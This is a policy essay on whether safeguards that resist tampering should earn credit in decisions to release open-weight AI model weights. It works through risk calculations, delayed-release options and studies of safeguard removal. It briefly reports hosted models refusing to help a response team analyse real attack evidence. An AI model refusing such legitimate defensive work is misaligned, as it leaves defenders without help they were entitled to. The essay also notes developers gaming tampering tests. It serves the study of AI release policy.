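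Suppose the developer publishes and someone posts an unprotected copy after five weeks. The updates would need another seven weeks, so the total harm would be 42 units. If the browser makers had agreed in advance to force the remaining updates through in three weeks, the total would be 24. The failure would also count against the next safeguard. With one early failure in nine, q would rise to 18 per cent, and an identical model would carry a risk of 17.1 units. The developer couldn't publish it until three more safeguards had lasted as long as predicted.

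#### Biology

Suppose the biology model, without its safeguard, adds a 0.5 per cent chance of an engineered epidemic each month. Restoring the missing knowledge takes eight months of laboratory work that nobody can skip, a far longer delay than any safeguard has achieved so far. The safeguard still earns no credit, because the planned masks and disease-detection network need 24 months and a substitute is likely after nine. Relaxing the rule about defences would lower the risk only to 0.9 per cent, nine times the limit.

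Suppose that governments had started work 20 months earlier, so that the defences were four months away and would cut the monthly chance to 0.02 per cent. The delay would then count, but the remaining risk would be 0.23 per cent, still over the limit. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the safeguard fails early. The testing scheme would need a record of 24 safeguards without an early failure to bring the risk below 0.1 per cent. More severe harms require a longer record before a delay can justify a release.

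#### Barely ahead of rivals

The last model is slightly better at hacking than open-weight models that people already use without safeguards. It would add one unit of harm a week for the five weeks until a rival catches up. That much harm is acceptable even with no safeguard, so nobody has to estimate how long a safeguard would last.

The decision-maker could keep such releases from adding up by applying the limit to each year's releases together, in which case three such releases would use up all 15 units. The developer should still include its safeguard, even though it earned no credit, because how long it lasts in public would be useful evidence about the next safeguard.

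### Why a decision-maker might give no credit

The procedure relies on forecasts to make an irreversible decision. In the browser example, the calculation stops at week 26, but people will be able to run the model for decades, with better tools and for purposes that nobody tested. It is unclear why a few months of protection should affect a permanent decision.

Safeguards that only delay removal should affect a release decision only if the risk after removal is also acceptable, and the procedure requires that. The procedure can't account for dangers that nobody foresaw, but neither can a policy of zero credit, since a model that passes the test without its safeguard can't be recalled after publication either.

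The history of failed claims is a harder objection to answer. TAR and RepNoise both looked much stronger in their developers' own tests than when Qi and colleagues re-tested them. A decision-maker who has seen this happen repeatedly has good reason to doubt the next claim, however careful the test.

For now, this objection succeeds. No independent testing scheme has a record, so q is 50 per cent and the browser model's remaining risk is 36.5 units, more than twice the limit of 15. The risk would fall below the limit only after five safeguards in a row had lasted as long as predicted. Developers could build that record on models that are safe to publish anyway. Attackers may not bother with a harmless model, so the developer or a public body would have to offer a prize for removing the safeguard.

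Partial credit also rewards developers for exaggerating how well their safeguards work, which would gain them nothing if safeguards earned no credit. If the browser model's safeguard lasted only 11 weeks, it would fail before the updates were finished and earn nothing, but the developer could change that decision by overstating the delay by three weeks. A developer could also be too optimistic about when the defences will be ready. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

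Independent estimates and the penalty for early failure would help, but a regulator that gets most of its information from the industry may still accept optimistic figures. Developers can also game a zero-credit rule, by attacking their own models half-heartedly and reporting a low R₁, but that rule leaves fewer numbers to dispute. It would be reasonable to set c at 0 for anything that could kill many people, where the procedure will rarely allow a release anyway, and to calculate credit only for harms that people can recover from.

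### Why a decision-maker might give more

If a safeguard that lasts 14 weeks earns no more credit than one that fails in five minutes, developers have little reason to pay for the better one. Their incentive is already weak. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language model families of 2025. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tests of tampering. Casper and colleagues also note that research on these safeguards is a risky investment with limited rewards.

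This is a good argument for giving more credit to safeguards that last longer. It doesn't support crediting every safeguard, since developers would then choose the cheapest. Other incentives are possible too. Governments could fund the research directly, and customers might pay for models whose safeguards survive ordinary fine-tuning.

A more generous policy would also count a safeguard's effect on people who never try to remove it. In Commey's model, skilled attackers remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but the safeguards still deter some opportunistic users. Commey's illustrative figures are that safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse but also reduce the benefit to legitimate defenders by 13 per cent. With those figures, a developer that has already decided to publish may do well to include even a weak safeguard.

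But whether to include a safeguard is a different question from whether to publish at all. Commey's deterrence also lasts indefinitely, but in practice much of it probably disappears once anyone can download an unprotected copy. Some will remain, because a casual user may not know about the copy, trust it or have the equipment to run it. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3.

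If lasting deterrence of this kind prevented a tenth of the harm after removal, the browser model's remaining risk would fall from 12.1 units to 10.9, or from 36.5 to 32.9 without a testing record. Neither decision would change. The effect would be larger for harassment or crude fraud, where unskilled people do most of the damage.

The strongest reason for generosity is that keeping weights private also does harm. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Commey recounts that the company's response team first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. This is a clear case of defenders needing a model they could run themselves,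 though one incident doesn't show how often that happens.

Commey also compares the net benefit of four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them and permanently restricted access in 18.3 per cent. With a wider range of assumptions, the two were almost level, at 33.4 and 32.3 per cent. Commey chose the assumptions to illustrate the arguments, not to match real data, so the percentages aren't probabilities, but they make it hard to defend either openness or restriction as a rule for every model.

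The benefits of openness should affect how much risk the decision-maker accepts, not the estimate of how long a safeguard will last. If an open browser model would help defenders enough to justify 40 units of harm, the developer could publish it today at 36.5 units. Everyone could then see that the decision depended on the benefits and argue about whether they justified the harm.

### Delaying the release instead

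A developer can also gain time by waiting to publish. If it keeps the browser model on its own servers for 12 weeks, the updates will be finished before any attacker has the weights. The table compares the options but leaves out misuse of the hosted version.

| Option | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Publish now without the safeguard | 67 units |
| Publish now with the safeguard | 12.1 units |
| Wait 12 weeks, then publish without the safeguard | 7 units |
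| Wait 12 weeks, then publish with the safeguard | 0.7 units |

Waiting is safer than relying on the safeguard, and doing both is safer still. If the updates run late, the developer can wait longer. But nobody can run or study the model independently during the 12-week wait. Waiting and then publishing with the safeguard avoids 11.4 more units than publishing with it now, so the wait is worthwhile if open access during those weeks is worth less than about one unit a week.

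*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of delay as a game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the published patch. When both got the same better model at once, the attacker had the advantage because it had fewer steps to complete. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34.

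Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone for 24 weeks brought the frequency back down to 0.27. This worked better than releasing the model to both at once or withholding it from both. Landolt and colleagues warn against treating the 24 weeks as a precise recommendation, because they had no public data on the downsides of waiting and took their figures for each model's abilities from a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. The case for giving defenders access first is stronger, because that policy did best in 80 to 95 per cent of trials that varied the estimates. In practice, Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox.

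A head start is worth little if defenders are slow. Commey calculates the chance that a typical defender finishes before an attacker gets a substitute and before the public release:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, and a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. A longer head start hardly helps, because attackers will usually have found a substitute already. The biology model has the same problem, since waiting gives defenders at most nine of the 24 months they need.

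Even a short wait before releasing a model's weights can be useful for testing. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service 11 days before it planned to publish the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI assessed the model's hacking ability in between. The developer also needs to be free to act on the results, which is easier if it approves hosted and open-weight releases separately. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek does this.

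Lawfare points out that delay postpones the benefits of new models along with the dangers. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding models back helps against misuse in the near term but probably makes it worse in the long term. If the public sees only old models, society could be less prepared when much better ones are suddenly released than if it had seen steady improvement. This is a serious objection to years of secrecy, but a much weaker one to keeping a model for twelve weeks on a hosted service that the public can already use.

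A company may also wait longer than safety requires, because a hosted model earns subscription revenue and customers can go elsewhere once the weights are public. Commey notes that these profits continue whether or not the restriction gives defenders any useful time. To guard against this, the developer could announce at the hosted launch which defences it is waiting for and let an outside body judge when they are ready. For the browser model, it would commit to publishing the weights once 90% of users had the updates.
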